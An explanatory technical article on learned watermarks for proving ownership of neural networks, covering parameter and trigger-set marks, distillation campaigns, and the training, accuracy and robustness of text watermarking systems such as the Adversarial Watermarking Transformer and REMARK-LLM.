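# Learned watermarks as proof of neural network ownership, and their lack of interpretability

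## Output watermarks and model ownership

A digital watermark is a hidden signal put into a file so that the file or its source can be recognised later. Owners of photographs, music and film have used watermarks for decades, and companies such as Google now put them into the images and text their AI models produce, mostly so that people can identify machine-made material. In a newer kind, the learned watermark, one neural network writes the signal into an output and a second network, trained together with the first, reads it back. No person writes down a rule for either step. Researchers have also proposed learned watermarks as evidence of ownership. A company that finds its signal in a text would present it as proof that the text came from its model, and might then argue that a competitor's whole model is a copy. The strength of that argument depends first on what the copier took.

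### Two ways to copy a model

A neural network consists of a layout of simple calculations and a long list of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts until the network does its job. The layout is often public, but the parameters are expensive to produce. In *Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Nagai, Uchida and colleagues pointed out that two applications with the same layout can perform differently because their makers trained them on different data, so a company's advantage comes more from the parameters than from the design. They therefore treated trained models as intellectual property, but left aside whether copyright law covers them.

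A neural network's parameters can be copied like any other file. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) considers a vendor who sells a model and later finds the customer reselling it. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes a leak and a licence breach, both from 2024. In January, an anonymous user posted online a large language model belonging to the French company Mistral, which an employee of one of Mistral's business partners had leaked. The same year, the Llama3-V team released a model derived from the openly available MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 without proper credit. Neither case needed a watermark to settle it, because Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak, and the Llama3-V team admitted the borrowing and withdrew its model. A watermark would matter when the accused party denies copying the model.

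The other way to copy is distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. The copier sends many questions to the stronger model (the teacher) and trains a new model (the student) to give similar answers, without seeing the teacher's parameters. Developers routinely distill their own models to get smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling someone else's is disputed. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distilling another developer's model often breaches its terms of use, and the student's abilities depend in part on how many outputs the copier can collect and how much computing power is available for training.

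Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three distillation campaigns against the company's Claude models, which together involved over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Chinese laboratory MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic identified the laboratories from IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases from what other firms had seen on their own platforms. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. All of this is evidence about who queried Claude, and none of it comes from examining the resulting models.

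In a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns published in September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies said part of the traffic ran through "transfer stations", a grey market of resellers that obscures where requests come from. China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* for the state newspaper Global Times.

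In the advisory, the agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek kept revising V3 during 2025, which may explain the entries. Still, outsiders have little means of checking which teacher contributed to which student, and a watermark in the student model might help them do so.

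The agencies recommended three immediate actions, none of which was watermarking: detect suspicious accounts and prompts, subtly alter the responses that suspected distillers receive, and share intelligence between companies. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) covers further mitigations, including rate limits, output obfuscation, adversarial testing and access controls, but does not mention watermarking among them. Altering responses is the measure most similar to watermarking. A company might shorten the reasoning in an answer, take a different correct route to it or vary the style, without telling the account holder. A watermark also changes the answer, but to make it recognisable afterwards, whereas the agencies want to make it less useful for training a student model.

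### Where an owner can put a mark

An owner who suspects that a model is a copy of theirs usually has only black-box access to it, meaning they can send it inputs and see its outputs. White-box access means having the parameters themselves. The kind of access needed to check for a watermark depends on where the watermark is located.

A watermark can be stored in a network's parameters. Nagai and colleagues trained an image classifier, a network that sorts pictures into categories, so that one of its layers held a string of 256 bits. To recover the string, the owner multiplies the layer's averaged parameters by a secret table of numbers and writes a 0 for each negative result and a 1 for every other result. The researchers could still recover the whole string after deleting 65% of the parameters. However, the check needs access to the parameters, known as white-box access, and a competitor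 who sells only the network's answers over the internet has no reason to provide it.

An owner can also place a watermark in the model's answers to a few secret inputs. Adi and colleagues trained a classifier to give preselected wrong labels to a secret set of images, the trigger set. The owner later sends those images to the suspect model and checks whether it returns the same wrong labels. This requires only black-box access, and an unrelated model is unlikely to make the same mistakes. Security researchers call such a planted response a backdoor and normally consider it a flaw. To prevent an owner from inventing the trigger set afterwards, Adi and colleagues have the owner lock it beforehand into a cryptographic commitment, a sealed record that its maker can open later but cannot change. They also criticised the parameter method, in the version that Uchida, Nagai and colleagues published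 in 2017, because an owner who reveals the secret key to prove a claim also shows everyone how to remove the mark, so the proof works only once.

A watermark can also be part of a model's ordinary outputs. For example, a chatbot's developer can build a faint signal into every answer. Anyone with the right detector can then check a page of text for the signal without querying a model.

All of these methods may work against theft of the parameter file, because the thief takes the whole network, including any backdoor. A student network made by distillation has new parameters, and perhaps a different layout, so it does not inherit a string embedded in one of the teacher's layers. It learns the trigger responses only if the copier happens to ask the trigger questions, which the owner chose to be unlikely. Output marks appeal to developers worried about campaigns of the kind the agencies describe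 because the marks are in the ordinary answers that the copier collects.

The drawback is that a mark in an output is, on its face, evidence about that output, not directly about the model. Adi and colleagues distinguished their method from an earlier proposal to watermark machine learning models through their outputs because the earlier method marked the outputs "rather than the model itself". Xu and colleagues count a method as text watermarking if it aims to trace generated content, even if the developer trains the signal into the parameters. They judge text watermarks in general insufficient for attributing a model, but allow that some can do so. An output mark can provide evidence about a distilled student only if the student picks up the signal by training on marked outputs, which makes it an inherited watermark.

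### Rules, keys and trained networks

The oldest output marks follow rules that a person wrote. Suppose an owner makes a list of synonym pairs, such as "begin"/"start" and "big"/"large", in which the first word of each pair stands for 0 and the second for 1. A text that uses "start" and then "big" carries the bits 1 and 0. Anyone with the list can read these bits, erase them or write others. Marks in formatting and sentence structure work on the same principle.

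A keyed watermark uses a public rule and a secret key. A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each from a list of candidates with assigned probabilities. At every step, the key and the preceding words determine which part of the vocabulary is favoured, and the model becomes slightly more likely to choose from that part. If half the vocabulary is favoured at each step, an unmarked text of 200 tokens will contain about 100 favoured tokens, and a marked text will contain noticeably more. Anyone with the key can work out which tokens were favoured, count them, and use a statistical formula to calculate how likely an unmarked text would be to contain at least that many.

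A learned watermark consists of two neural networks, with no list or key. The encoder takes an output and a signature, the string of bits the owner wants to embed and later look for, and returns a slightly changed output. The decoder takes an output and returns a string of bits. The Adversarial Watermarking Transformer, an early system of this kind for text, makes small wording changes to a finished passage so that its decoder can recover the signature. Xu and colleagues classify this approach as neural rewriting.

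Researchers score the decoder by its bit accuracy, the share of signature bits that it reads correctly. If the signature is 1011 and the decoder returns 1001, the bit accuracy is 75%. Guessing gives about 50%, so a decoder that gets 55% of the bits right has learned very little. The decoder returns a string for any input, marked or not, so the string is meaningful only when compared with a signature that the owner fixed beforehand.

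The two networks learn how to hide the bits during training, without engineers specifying a method. They are trained on a loss, a single number computed from a network's output that is large when the output is bad. At each step, the training program computes the loss on an example, works out for each parameter whether a small increase or decrease would lower the loss, and moves every parameter a little in that direction. It repeats this a very large number of times. To train for two goals at once, engineers add two losses together, with a weight that sets their relative importance.

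The parameter mark of Nagai and colleagues is a simple case. They trained their classifier on

$E = E_0 + \lambda E_R$

where $E_0$ measures how badly the network classifies pictures, $E_R$ measures how badly its parameters encode the secret string, and $\lambda$ is the weight, which they set at 0.01. For $E_R$ they multiply the parameters by the secret table and squeeze each result into a number $y$ between 0 and 1, which stands for how firmly the parameters encode a 1. If the owner wants a 1 in that position, the loss is $-\ln y$, so a $y$ of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and a $y$ of 0.1 costs about 2.3. If the owner wants a 0, the loss is $-\ln(1-y)$ and the costs swap round. Writing the string directly into a finished network damaged its performance. Adding the second loss during training did not, and the explanation they offer is that a large network has many roughly equally good settings of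 its parameters, so that the extra term only has to steer training towards one that also spells out the string.

This is not a learned watermark under the definitions here, because anyone with the table can read it by hand with one multiplication and a check of the sign. A learned watermark is trained with one loss for the bits that the decoder misreads and another for the distance between the marked output and the original. Neither loss specifies where the signal should go or what form it should take. The method that training finds is spread across the parameters of both networks, and critics object that nobody can explain a reading well enough to vouch for it.

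### What a mark has to do

Researchers broadly agree on the requirements, though the names vary from paper to paper. The owner must be able to read the mark when it is present, and the test must avoid false positives, where it finds a mark in an unmarked output. False positives are the dangerous errors in an ownership claim because each one accuses the wrong party.

A watermark must also preserve the quality of the output, and what counts as quality depends on what carries the mark, as Nagai and colleagues observe. A marked image should look the same to a viewer, whereas the appearance of a marked network's parameters doesn't matter as long as the network still does its task. Marked text should still read well and mean the same thing. Text leaves less room for a watermark than an image does, because only a few words in a sentence can be changed acceptably, while thousands of pixels can be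 altered slightly without anyone noticing.

Outsiders should not be able to detect the mark, because detecting it makes it much easier to remove. Designers of a learned watermark can train for this by adding a discriminator, a network trained to tell marked outputs from unmarked ones, and raising the encoder's loss whenever the discriminator succeeds.

Finally, the mark has to survive edits. An image may be compressed, cropped or resized, and text may be reworded. For a mark in the parameters, Nagai and colleagues list fine-tuning (further training on a new task), model compression, and overwriting, where an attacker embeds a second mark by the same method to try to destroy the first. These requirements conflict. A stronger signal is easier to read and harder to remove, but it degrades the output more and is easier to notice. A longer signature can distinguish more owners or customers, but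 it takes more changes to embed.

A watermark meant to prove ownership, unlike one that only labels machine-made content, must also hold up against other people's claims to the model. Adi and colleagues define two requirements for this, each as a game that an attacker should almost never win. In the first, the attacker produces a key before the owner creates the marked model, and wins if the key verifies on that model without the attacker ever having seen it. In the second, the attacker gets the marked model and the public half of the owner's key, and wins by convincing a third party that the model is the attacker's own. For a learned watermark, the equivalent of a forged key would be the attacker's own decoder and a matching signature.

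## How a watermark is learned end to end

Abdelnabi and Fritz (2020), in *Adversarial Watermarking Transformer*, built the first system that learns to hide a signature in text end to end, meaning that one training process adjusts all its networks together. They had no examples of correctly marked text to train on, so the system had to learn which words to replace, and with what, using only losses computed on its output.

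The idea came from images. In *HiDDeN*, Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues (2018) trained an encoder and a decoder together to hide a message in a picture. Changes too small for people to notice were already known to alter a neural network's output, and they used such changes to carry information. Text is harder because a pixel can be changed slightly, but a word is either replaced or not. Much of the design of the Adversarial Watermarking Transformer (2020) deals with this problem. Newer watermarks for language models mostly hide their bits elsewhere. According to *CertMark* (Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda, 2026), the leading ones that carry several bits bias the probabilities from which the model picks its next token. The Adversarial Watermarking Transformer is still a good system to study first, because it has few parts and its makers published the training settings.

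### One passage and four bits

Abdelnabi and Fritz trained on WikiText-2, a collection of well-rated Wikipedia articles, cut into 80-word passages. Each passage gets one of 16 possible four-bit signatures. As an invented example, suppose one passage contains the sentence "The council built a new bridge over the river and opened it in May", and its signature is 1011.

The encoder is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, and updates that vector using the vectors of other words in the passage. A small extra layer turns the four bits into a vector, which the encoder adds to its representation of the passage. The encoder uses the combined representation to assign a probability to every word in its vocabulary at each of the 80 positions. At most positions, nearly all the probability goes to the original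 word. At a few, some of it goes to other words. For the position of "over", for example, the encoder might assign 0.6 to "over", 0.3 to "across" and 0.1 to "above". A different signature would shift the probabilities differently. The encoder then draws one word per position, and the 80 drawn words are the marked passage.

The decoder is another transformer. It receives the marked passage, but not the original or the signature, and returns four numbers between 0 and 1. Numbers above 0.5 count as 1 and the rest count as 0. If the signature is 1011 and the decoder returns 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4, the result is 1010, and the fourth bit is wrong.

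The discriminator is used only during training, when it receives original and marked passages and estimates the probability that each one is unmarked. Four bits are weak evidence on their own, so for a longer document the owner marks successive passages and runs a significance test on all the bits together.

### Training through discrete words

Training the encoder requires calculating how a small change in one of its parameters would affect the decoder's errors. Drawing a word prevents this calculation. If the probability of "across" rises from 0.30 to 0.31, the draw will nearly always produce the same word as before, so the decoder will receive the same passage and the loss will not change. Rarely, the word changes and the loss jumps. Neither case provides a slope for training to follow, so the decoder's errors cannot be used to correct the encoder.

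Abdelnabi and Fritz got past this with a method from Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. The method begins by taking the logarithm of each word's probability, adding a separate random number to each, and choosing the word with the largest total. The random numbers must follow the Gumbel distribution, which a computer can sample by drawing $u$ evenly between 0 and 1 and computing $g = -\ln(-\ln u)$. With this noise, each word is chosen with exactly its original probability. The randomness now comes from the added numbers, and the encoder's probabilities enter through ordinary arithmetic.

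One obstacle remains, because "choose the largest" is still a jump. Jang and colleagues replace it during training with a formula that gives every word a share:

$$y_i = \frac{\exp((\ln \pi_i + g_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp((\ln \pi_j + g_j)/\tau)}$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the probability of word $i$, $g_i$ is its random number, and $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the random numbers for "over", "across" and "above" are 0.2, 1.1 and −0.5. The totals are then about −0.31, −0.10 and −2.80, so "across" has the highest. At a temperature of 0.5, the value Abdelnabi and Fritz used, the shares are about 0.40 for "over", 0.60 for "across" and almost nothing for "above". At 0.1, "across" gets 0.89, and at 10 the three shares are nearly equal.

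These shares change smoothly with the probabilities, so the program can compute a slope. At a low temperature, the shares resemble a real choice of one word, but the slopes vary widely from draw to draw. A high temperature steadies the slopes, but the shares no longer look much like a choice.

A real text cannot contain 60% of "across" and 40% of "over", so a decoder trained on such blends might come to depend on proportions that disappear in the written passage. The watermark therefore uses what Jang and colleagues call the straight-through version. The decoder and the discriminator receive only the winning word, but on the way back the program calculates slopes as if they had received the shares. Although approximate, these slopes were good enough to train the encoder. *REMARK-LLM* (Zhang, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) later used Gumbel-Softmax for the same purpose in another text watermark.

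### Three losses that compete

In the first stage of training, the encoder answers to three losses. The reconstruction loss measures how far it strays from the original passage:

$$L_{rec} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i(w_i)$$

where $n$ is the number of words and $p_i(w_i)$ is the probability that the encoder gives to the original word at position $i$. A probability of 0.99 for the original word costs about 0.01 at that position, and a probability of 0.6 costs about 0.51. This loss pushes the encoder to copy. It takes account of the original word's probability and nothing else, so it makes no difference whether the remaining probability goes to a near-synonym or to an absurd word. That turns out to matter a good deal.

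The message loss measures how badly the decoder reads the signature:

$$L_{m} = -\frac{1}{q}\sum_{k=1}^{q} \left[ m_k \ln \tilde{m}_k + (1-m_k)\ln(1-\tilde{m}_k) \right]$$

where $q$ is the number of bits, $m_k$ is the true bit and $\tilde{m}_k$ is the decoder's number for it. It is the same penalty that Nagai and colleagues applied to bits stored in parameters. For the signature 1011 and the outputs 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4, it comes to about 0.37. A decoder that returns 0.5 every time, which is the same as knowing nothing, costs 0.69. This loss trains both networks. It makes the decoder a better reader, and it moves the encoder towards changes that the decoder can tell apart.

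The adversarial loss comes from the discriminator, which gives each passage $S$ a probability $A(S)$ of being unmarked. If $S'$ is the marked version of $S$, the discriminator trains to lower $-\ln A(S) - \ln(1 - A(S'))$, which is small when it classifies both passages correctly. The encoder trains to lower the adversarial loss $L_A = -\ln A(S')$, which is small when the discriminator classifies the marked passage as unmarked. As the discriminator gets better at detecting a pattern in the encoder's output, that pattern raises $L_A$, and the encoder learns to avoid it.

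The first stage minimises the weighted sum

$$L_1 = w_{rec} L_{rec} + w_m L_m + w_A L_A$$

and its three terms do not want the same passage. An exact copy is the best possible output for reconstruction and leaves the discriminator nothing to find, but it contains no signature. Conspicuous changes that differ sharply from one signature to the next would be best for the message.

The encoder can also learn to copy quickly, because the reconstruction target is its own input. The message loss falls only once the encoder and decoder begin to agree on how changes to the input represent the message. Early in training, the decoder gives the encoder very little guidance on which changes to make, while every change immediately raises the reconstruction loss. If the two losses had equal weights, training could easily settle on a near-perfect copy and a decoder that guesses. Abdelnabi and Fritz therefore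 recommend giving the message loss a much larger weight, for example five times that of the reconstruction loss.

Image watermarks have the same problem, and Souček, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) show in *Pixel Seal* how easily such training fails. Their Meta system hides 256 bits in a picture. Adding a loss on the difference between the marked and original pictures changed little at a weight of 0.1, but at 1.0 the system learned no watermark and bit accuracy stayed at 50%. Accuracy also stayed at 50% when they switched on the discriminator at the start of training, or when they held the mark to its final faint strength from the start. Training worked when the networks learned an obvious mark first and made it invisible afterwards. For text, Abdelnabi and Fritz kept the discriminator on throughout and relied on the loss weights.

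### Fine-tuning for meaning and fluency

None of the three losses measures whether the marked passage makes sense. The discriminator penalises some nonsense, but a changed word can be ordinary and still reverse a sentence's meaning. Abdelnabi and Fritz therefore add a second stage, which continues training the network from the first stage and uses two other existing networks, kept fixed, to evaluate its output.

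The meaning loss is the distance between the InferSent vectors of the original and the marked version. InferSent is a network that maps sentences with similar meanings to similar vectors. The fluency loss uses a language model, AWD-LSTM, trained on the same Wikipedia text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each word of the marked passage, given the words before it. An unexpected word therefore raises the loss even when it has the right meaning. The Gumbel-Softmax step lets gradients from both losses pass back through the chosen words to the encoder.

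The project's code page, which Abdelnabi published as *Adversarial Watermarking Transformer (AWT)*, gives the commands for both stages, including the weights:

| Loss | What lowers it | Weight in first stage | Weight in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | The encoder gives each original word a high probability | 1.5 | 2 |
| Message | The decoder's bits match the signature | 5 | 6 |
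| Adversarial | The discriminator takes marked text for unmarked text | 1.5 | 1 |
| Meaning | The two sentence vectors lie close together | not used | 6 |
| Fluency | The language model finds the marked text probable | not used | 1.3 |

In these commands the message loss has about 3.3 times the weight of the reconstruction loss in the first stage and three times in fine-tuning, so "five times" is only a rough guide. The weights in different rows are also not directly comparable, because the losses have different natural sizes and a weight of 6 on a small loss may count for less than a weight of 2 on a large one. The message weight goes up in fine-tuning, when two more losses are added to keep the text close to the original. Each stage runs for 200 passes over the training text.

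### Good changes and bad ones

The trained encoder changes very little of the text. *Watermarking Text Generated by Black-Box Language Models* (2023) reports that it mostly replaces inconspicuous words, such as prepositions, conjunctions and symbols, with similar ones. In the invented passage, "a new bridge over the river" might become "a new bridge across the river", a change readers are unlikely to notice. The losses also constrain these words least. A preposition often has an alternative that is almost as probable in the same place, so swapping it barely affects fluency or the sentence vector.

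Some of its changes damage the text. Yoo, Ahn and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-bit Natural Language Watermarking through Invariant Features*, retrained the system and found that it often repeated words or replaced pronouns. Repeating "the" is a minor flaw, but replacing "she" with "he" changes who did something. Yoo and colleagues suspect that such changes give the decoder an especially clear signal, which would explain why training keeps them despite the damage.

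The version without the discriminator shows the same tendency most strongly, replacing ordinary words with rare names such as "Bunbury" and "Milton". The reconstruction loss penalizes a strange substitute no more than a fitting one, and strange words are the easiest for the decoder to detect. A discriminator quickly stops this, since it can easily recognize a passage about a bridge that mentions Bunbury for no reason. For the same reason, an outsider could find the mark by comparing word counts.

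Abdelnabi and Fritz measured the effect of fine-tuning and the discriminator in an ablation, an experiment that removes components to find out what they contribute. They scored each version by bit accuracy and by the distance between the original and marked passages under SBERT, a network that turns sentences into vectors. Identical vectors have a distance of zero. The full system reached a bit accuracy of 97.04% and a distance of 1.26, compared with 96.15% and 2.29 for the version with neither part. Together, the two parts nearly halved the distance and slightly raised bit accuracy.

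The rise is surprising if the losses compete, but it probably happens because removing the fine-tuning also removes 200 passes of training in which the message loss kept its high weight. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the discriminator. When Souček and colleagues removed only the discriminator from an image watermarking model, accuracy under a combination of cropping, compression and brightness changes rose from 94% to 97%, and the marks became about twice as noticeable by their measure, which is the expected trade-off.

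The ablation measures distance with SBERT, a different network from InferSent, which supplied the meaning loss in training, so the lower distance is not just the result of training against the metric. But sentence vectors can miss changes in meaning. Yoo and colleagues give the example of a review in which "and" became "but" between two compliments, and an automatic similarity score rated the altered sentence 0.994 out of 1. The Adversarial Watermarking Transformer often changes conjunctions, so its distance of 1.26 may understate the harm to meaning.

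Human raters found larger differences between the methods than an automatic similarity score did. In a small study by Yoo and colleagues, with five annotators and 20 samples, the annotators rated the system's marked text 1.32 points less fluent than the original, and the text from two competing methods about 0.25 points less fluent. The system scored 2.97 for preserving meaning, compared with 3.90 and 4.22 for the competitors. On WikiText-2, the automatic score had put all three within half a percentage point of each other.

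### Whether an outsider can detect the mark

If the discriminator can't find the mark at the end of training, that is weak evidence of secrecy, because the encoder adapted to that particular network throughout training. Abdelnabi and Fritz therefore trained new classifiers, after the encoder was finished, to separate marked text from unmarked text. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that were marked with the share of marked texts that were flagged. A perfect classifier scores 1, and flipping a coin scores about 0.5 on an even mixture of marked and unmarked texts.

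A transformer classifier scored 0.89 against the version without a discriminator but only 0.53, close to chance, against the full system. A simpler classifier based on word counts scored 0.98 against the version without a discriminator. That score should not be compared with the 0.53, because it came from a different type of classifier and from long paragraphs, which gave it more words to count. The transformer classifier was small, with only three layers according to the code page, and an outsider with a far larger language model might do better.

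The classifier's score of 0.53 also depends on selecting the marked texts for fluency. Because the encoder draws its words at random, running it again on the same passage gives a different marked version. The owner can produce 20 versions and keep the one the language model judges most fluent. That version will tend to have few changes, which leaves the decoder little to decode. Bit accuracy in this setting was 86.3%. The 97.04% in the ablation comes from a setting that gives quality lower priority, so the system's two best-known figures, 97% accuracy and near-chance detection, do not occur together.

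If errors fall independently, a bit accuracy of 97.04% means that the decoder gets all four bits right in about 89% of passages, while 86.3% means that it does so in about 55%. An owner can make up for these errors with more text. The code page includes a method that writes the same signature into several passages and averages the decoder's numbers over all of them before rounding to bits. It also includes an option to leave a passage unmarked if marking would damage it too much. With the thresholds that Abdelnabi and Fritz used, the encoder marked between 75% and 95% of passages. Both options mean that the owner needs a longer document to reach the same confidence.

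### How the figures held up

All of these numbers come from hiding four bits in 80 words of Wikipedia text, and accuracy falls quickly outside those conditions. Zhang and colleagues retested the system at 80 words with longer signatures. On WikiText-2 they report the same 97.04% accuracy at four bits, 78.18% at eight, and 50% at 16, which is no better than guessing. Accuracy also fell on text unlike the training data. When trained on Wikipedia and tested on research abstracts written by people, the system read only 71.39% of the four bits correctly. When trained on a chatbot's answers to questions, it read 96.32% correctly in other such answers and 83.81% in abstracts rewritten by ChatGPT.

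Yoo and colleagues tested one bit for every ten words, twice the original density, and found that the decoder misread 26.4% of bits on WikiText-2 before anyone had edited the text. That agrees fairly well with the eight-bit result of Zhang and colleagues. The error was about 10 to 11% on two novels, *Dracula* and *Wuthering Heights*. Training never converged on a set of film reviews, so Yoo and colleagues reported no result for them.

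Both groups were promoting their own systems and had no particular reason to get the best results from an older one. But their separate retests agree, and the mechanism predicts the result. Eighty words offer only so many places where a word can be swapped with little damage to the text. Each extra bit needs its own distinguishable pattern of swaps, so beyond a certain message length the message loss can fall only if the encoder damages the text, which the other losses prevent. Unfamiliar text causes a different problem, because the decoder has learned to detect patterns against a background of encyclopaedia prose. This is a serious limit for a developer whose chatbot writes everything from emails to computer code.

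### What "adversarial" means

"Adversarial" in the system's name means that the encoder is trained to produce marked text that a discriminator cannot tell from ordinary text. The discriminator is not trained to damage the mark. Souček and colleagues call the training of their image watermark "adversarial-only" because they dropped the usual losses on the difference between the marked and original pictures and relied on the discriminator to keep the mark invisible, though they kept the message loss.

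Researchers also call the damage they simulate during training "attacks". Zhu and colleagues blurred, cropped and compressed their marked pictures before passing them to the decoder, so the encoder had to find signals that survive such treatment. The rounding in compression blocks the slopes, much as choosing a word does, so they trained with smooth approximations of compression. For text, Zhang and colleagues randomly deleted, added and replaced words in the marked passage, and computed a message loss on both the damaged and clean copies. Souček and colleagues combined simulated edits with a discriminator. They found that the two interfere, since a discriminator that is better at removing visible traces leaves a mark that survives fewer edits. Abdelnabi and Fritz used a discriminator without simulated edits.

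The real opponent is a person who has the marked text after release and wants to remove the watermark. The Frontier Model Forum's term "adversarial distillation" describes an attack of this kind. Zhang and colleagues describe the opponent as a customer who can query the language model but has neither the watermarking networks nor the unmarked originals, and who needs the text to remain useful. This customer might train a classifier to detect the watermark, edit words at random, have another language model rephrase the text, or run it through a second watermarking system. Real opponents don't have to limit themselves to the kinds of damage that the designers simulated. Yoo and colleagues acknowledge this about their own tests, calling their automatic edits a rough estimate of what real adversaries might do.

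The fresh classifiers in the secrecy test represented such an opponent. Abdelnabi and Fritz also tried removing and replacing words, and trained a second copy of their system to write a new signature over the old one. They ran all of these tests after training, so no loss had trained the encoder or decoder to resist them.

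## Learned watermarks in rewriting, in word choice and in images

The Adversarial Watermarking Transformer hides its signature in a finished passage by swapping single words, and it runs out of suitable places at about four bits per 80 words. Later systems also train an encoder and a decoder together but put the signal elsewhere. REMARK-LLM and its successors rewrite the whole passage, so any part of the wording can carry bits. Other systems add the signal earlier, while the language model is choosing each token. In images, the encoder adds a faint pattern to the pixels. Where the signal is placed determines how many bits fit, who can add the mark and which kinds of output it damages.

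### Rewriting the whole passage

For REMARK-LLM, Zhang and colleagues used a sequence-to-sequence model as the encoder, which takes in a whole text and writes a new one, as in translation. They started from T5, a model already trained on a large body of English text. One half of T5 turns each token of the passage into a vector, and the program adds the signature to these vectors, as in the older system. The other half then gives each word in the vocabulary a probability at each position. During training, Gumbel-Softmax turns these probabilities into words. A separate transformer serves as the decoder.

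Training uses two losses and no discriminator. One loss penalizes misread bits, counted on clean and randomly edited copies, and the other penalizes departures from the original. Zhang and colleagues call the second a semantic loss, but its formula is the reconstruction loss of the Adversarial Watermarking Transformer. An encoder trained this way could simply copy its input, so they hide half of the input tokens at random, and the encoder has to fill the gaps. Raising the hidden share from 30% to 70% when marking a text increased bit accuracy from 91.73% to 96.22%, but it lowered BLEU-4, a score from 0 to 1 for how many four-word sequences two texts share, from 0.45 to 0.12.

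Choosing the most probable word at each position separately tends to give clumsy sentences, so REMARK-LLM uses beam search to mark a real passage. Beam search builds several versions in parallel and keeps the most probable ones as it goes. REMARK-LLM repeats the search with different amounts of random noise, runs the decoder on every finished candidate, and keeps the one with the most correct bits. The owner can count the correct bits because they know the signature. The published accuracies therefore describe the best of several attempts.

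Zhang and colleagues compared the two systems on passages of 80 tokens:

| Test text | Bits | Adversarial Watermarking Transformer | REMARK-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT answers | 4 | 96.32% | 97.01% |
| ChatGPT answers | 8 | 74.08% | 95.59% |
| ChatGPT answers | 16 | 50.00% | 73.46% |
| Research abstracts, after training on Wikipedia | 4 | 71.39% | 96.85% |
| Research abstracts, after training on Wikipedia | 8 | 63.78% | 88.85% |

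The two systems perform about equally well with four-bit signatures on familiar text. With eight bits on ChatGPT answers, REMARK-LLM recovers the whole signature in about 70% of passages and the older system in about 9%, assuming errors are independent. REMARK-LLM's four-bit accuracy barely drops from Wikipedia to abstracts, which Zhang and colleagues credit to starting from a pre-trained model. Neither system is very useful at 16 bits. Longer signatures need longer texts. When 64 bits were spread over 640 tokens, REMARK-LLM read them with 95.61% accuracy on ChatGPT answers and 91% to 94% on text from three other language models.

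REMARK-LLM rewrites text much more freely than the older Adversarial Watermarking Transformer, which makes swaps. At eight bits on ChatGPT answers, their BLEU-4 scores were 0.45 and 0.84, although their scores on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning were close, at 0.92 and 0.96. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the marked texts keep their meaning, but their own examples don't fully support this. In one, "During inflation, the universe expands at an incredibly fast rate" became "During time, the universe expands at an infinite incredibly fast rate", which no longer mentions inflation. In a mathematical abstract, "quotienting out by a suitable ideal" became "particle out ideal". The decoder recovered all eight bits from both passages.

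Zhang and colleagues' comparison with a keyed watermark is less informative. The keyed method works only while a model is generating text, so they gave a language model the first 40 tokens of each document, had it write the next 80 with the watermark on, and scored the result by its similarity to the original text. It scored 0.62 on ChatGPT answers, which they take as evidence that keyed marks distort meaning. But a fresh continuation will differ from the original whether or not it carries a mark, while REMARK-LLM received the original as input. The accuracies aren't comparable either. The keyed test gives a yes or no, and they counted a passage as a success if it passed a threshold, so the keyed method's accuracy stays at 99.43% whether the learned systems hide four bits or 16.

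### Paraphrasers trained by reward

REMARK-LLM did worse when Xu, Jia and colleagues (2024) tested it on news-style web text. *Robust Multi-bit Text Watermark with LLM-based Paraphrasers* reports a bit accuracy of 76.63% at four bits and 69.53% at eight. The paper promotes a competing system, but the gap is large enough to suggest that REMARK-LLM's good transfer to research abstracts doesn't extend to all prose.

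Their own encoder consists of two copies of TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, which learn to paraphrase in slightly different ways. One copy writes the sentences that should carry a 0, and the other writes those that should carry a 1. The signature 1011 therefore takes four sentences, and a longer text can hold a longer signature. The decoder is a third TinyLlama, which labels each sentence 0 or 1.

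Xu, Jia and colleagues trained the paraphrasers by reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, a program gives it a numerical reward, and training makes the choices behind high rewards more likely. Only the finished text and its score are needed, so the method avoids the problem of computing slopes through discrete words. The reward for a marked text is

$$r = \lambda_w r_w + \lambda_s r_s$$

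where $r_w$ is the number of bits that the decoder gets right, $r_s$ is the similarity to the original according to a separate network, and the weights are 0.1 and 1.0. A further penalty keeps the paraphrasers from drifting far from their starting behaviour. The decoder and the paraphrasers take turns: the decoder trains on the newest paraphrases, and its readings then supply the reward for the next update of the paraphrasers.

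This arrangement is hard to start because if both paraphrasers write alike, the decoder has nothing to learn from, and the rewards based on its output are random. Xu, Jia and colleagues therefore first trained the pair on ordinary paraphrases, with an extra term that made their word probabilities differ. They report that the final result depends heavily on this step.

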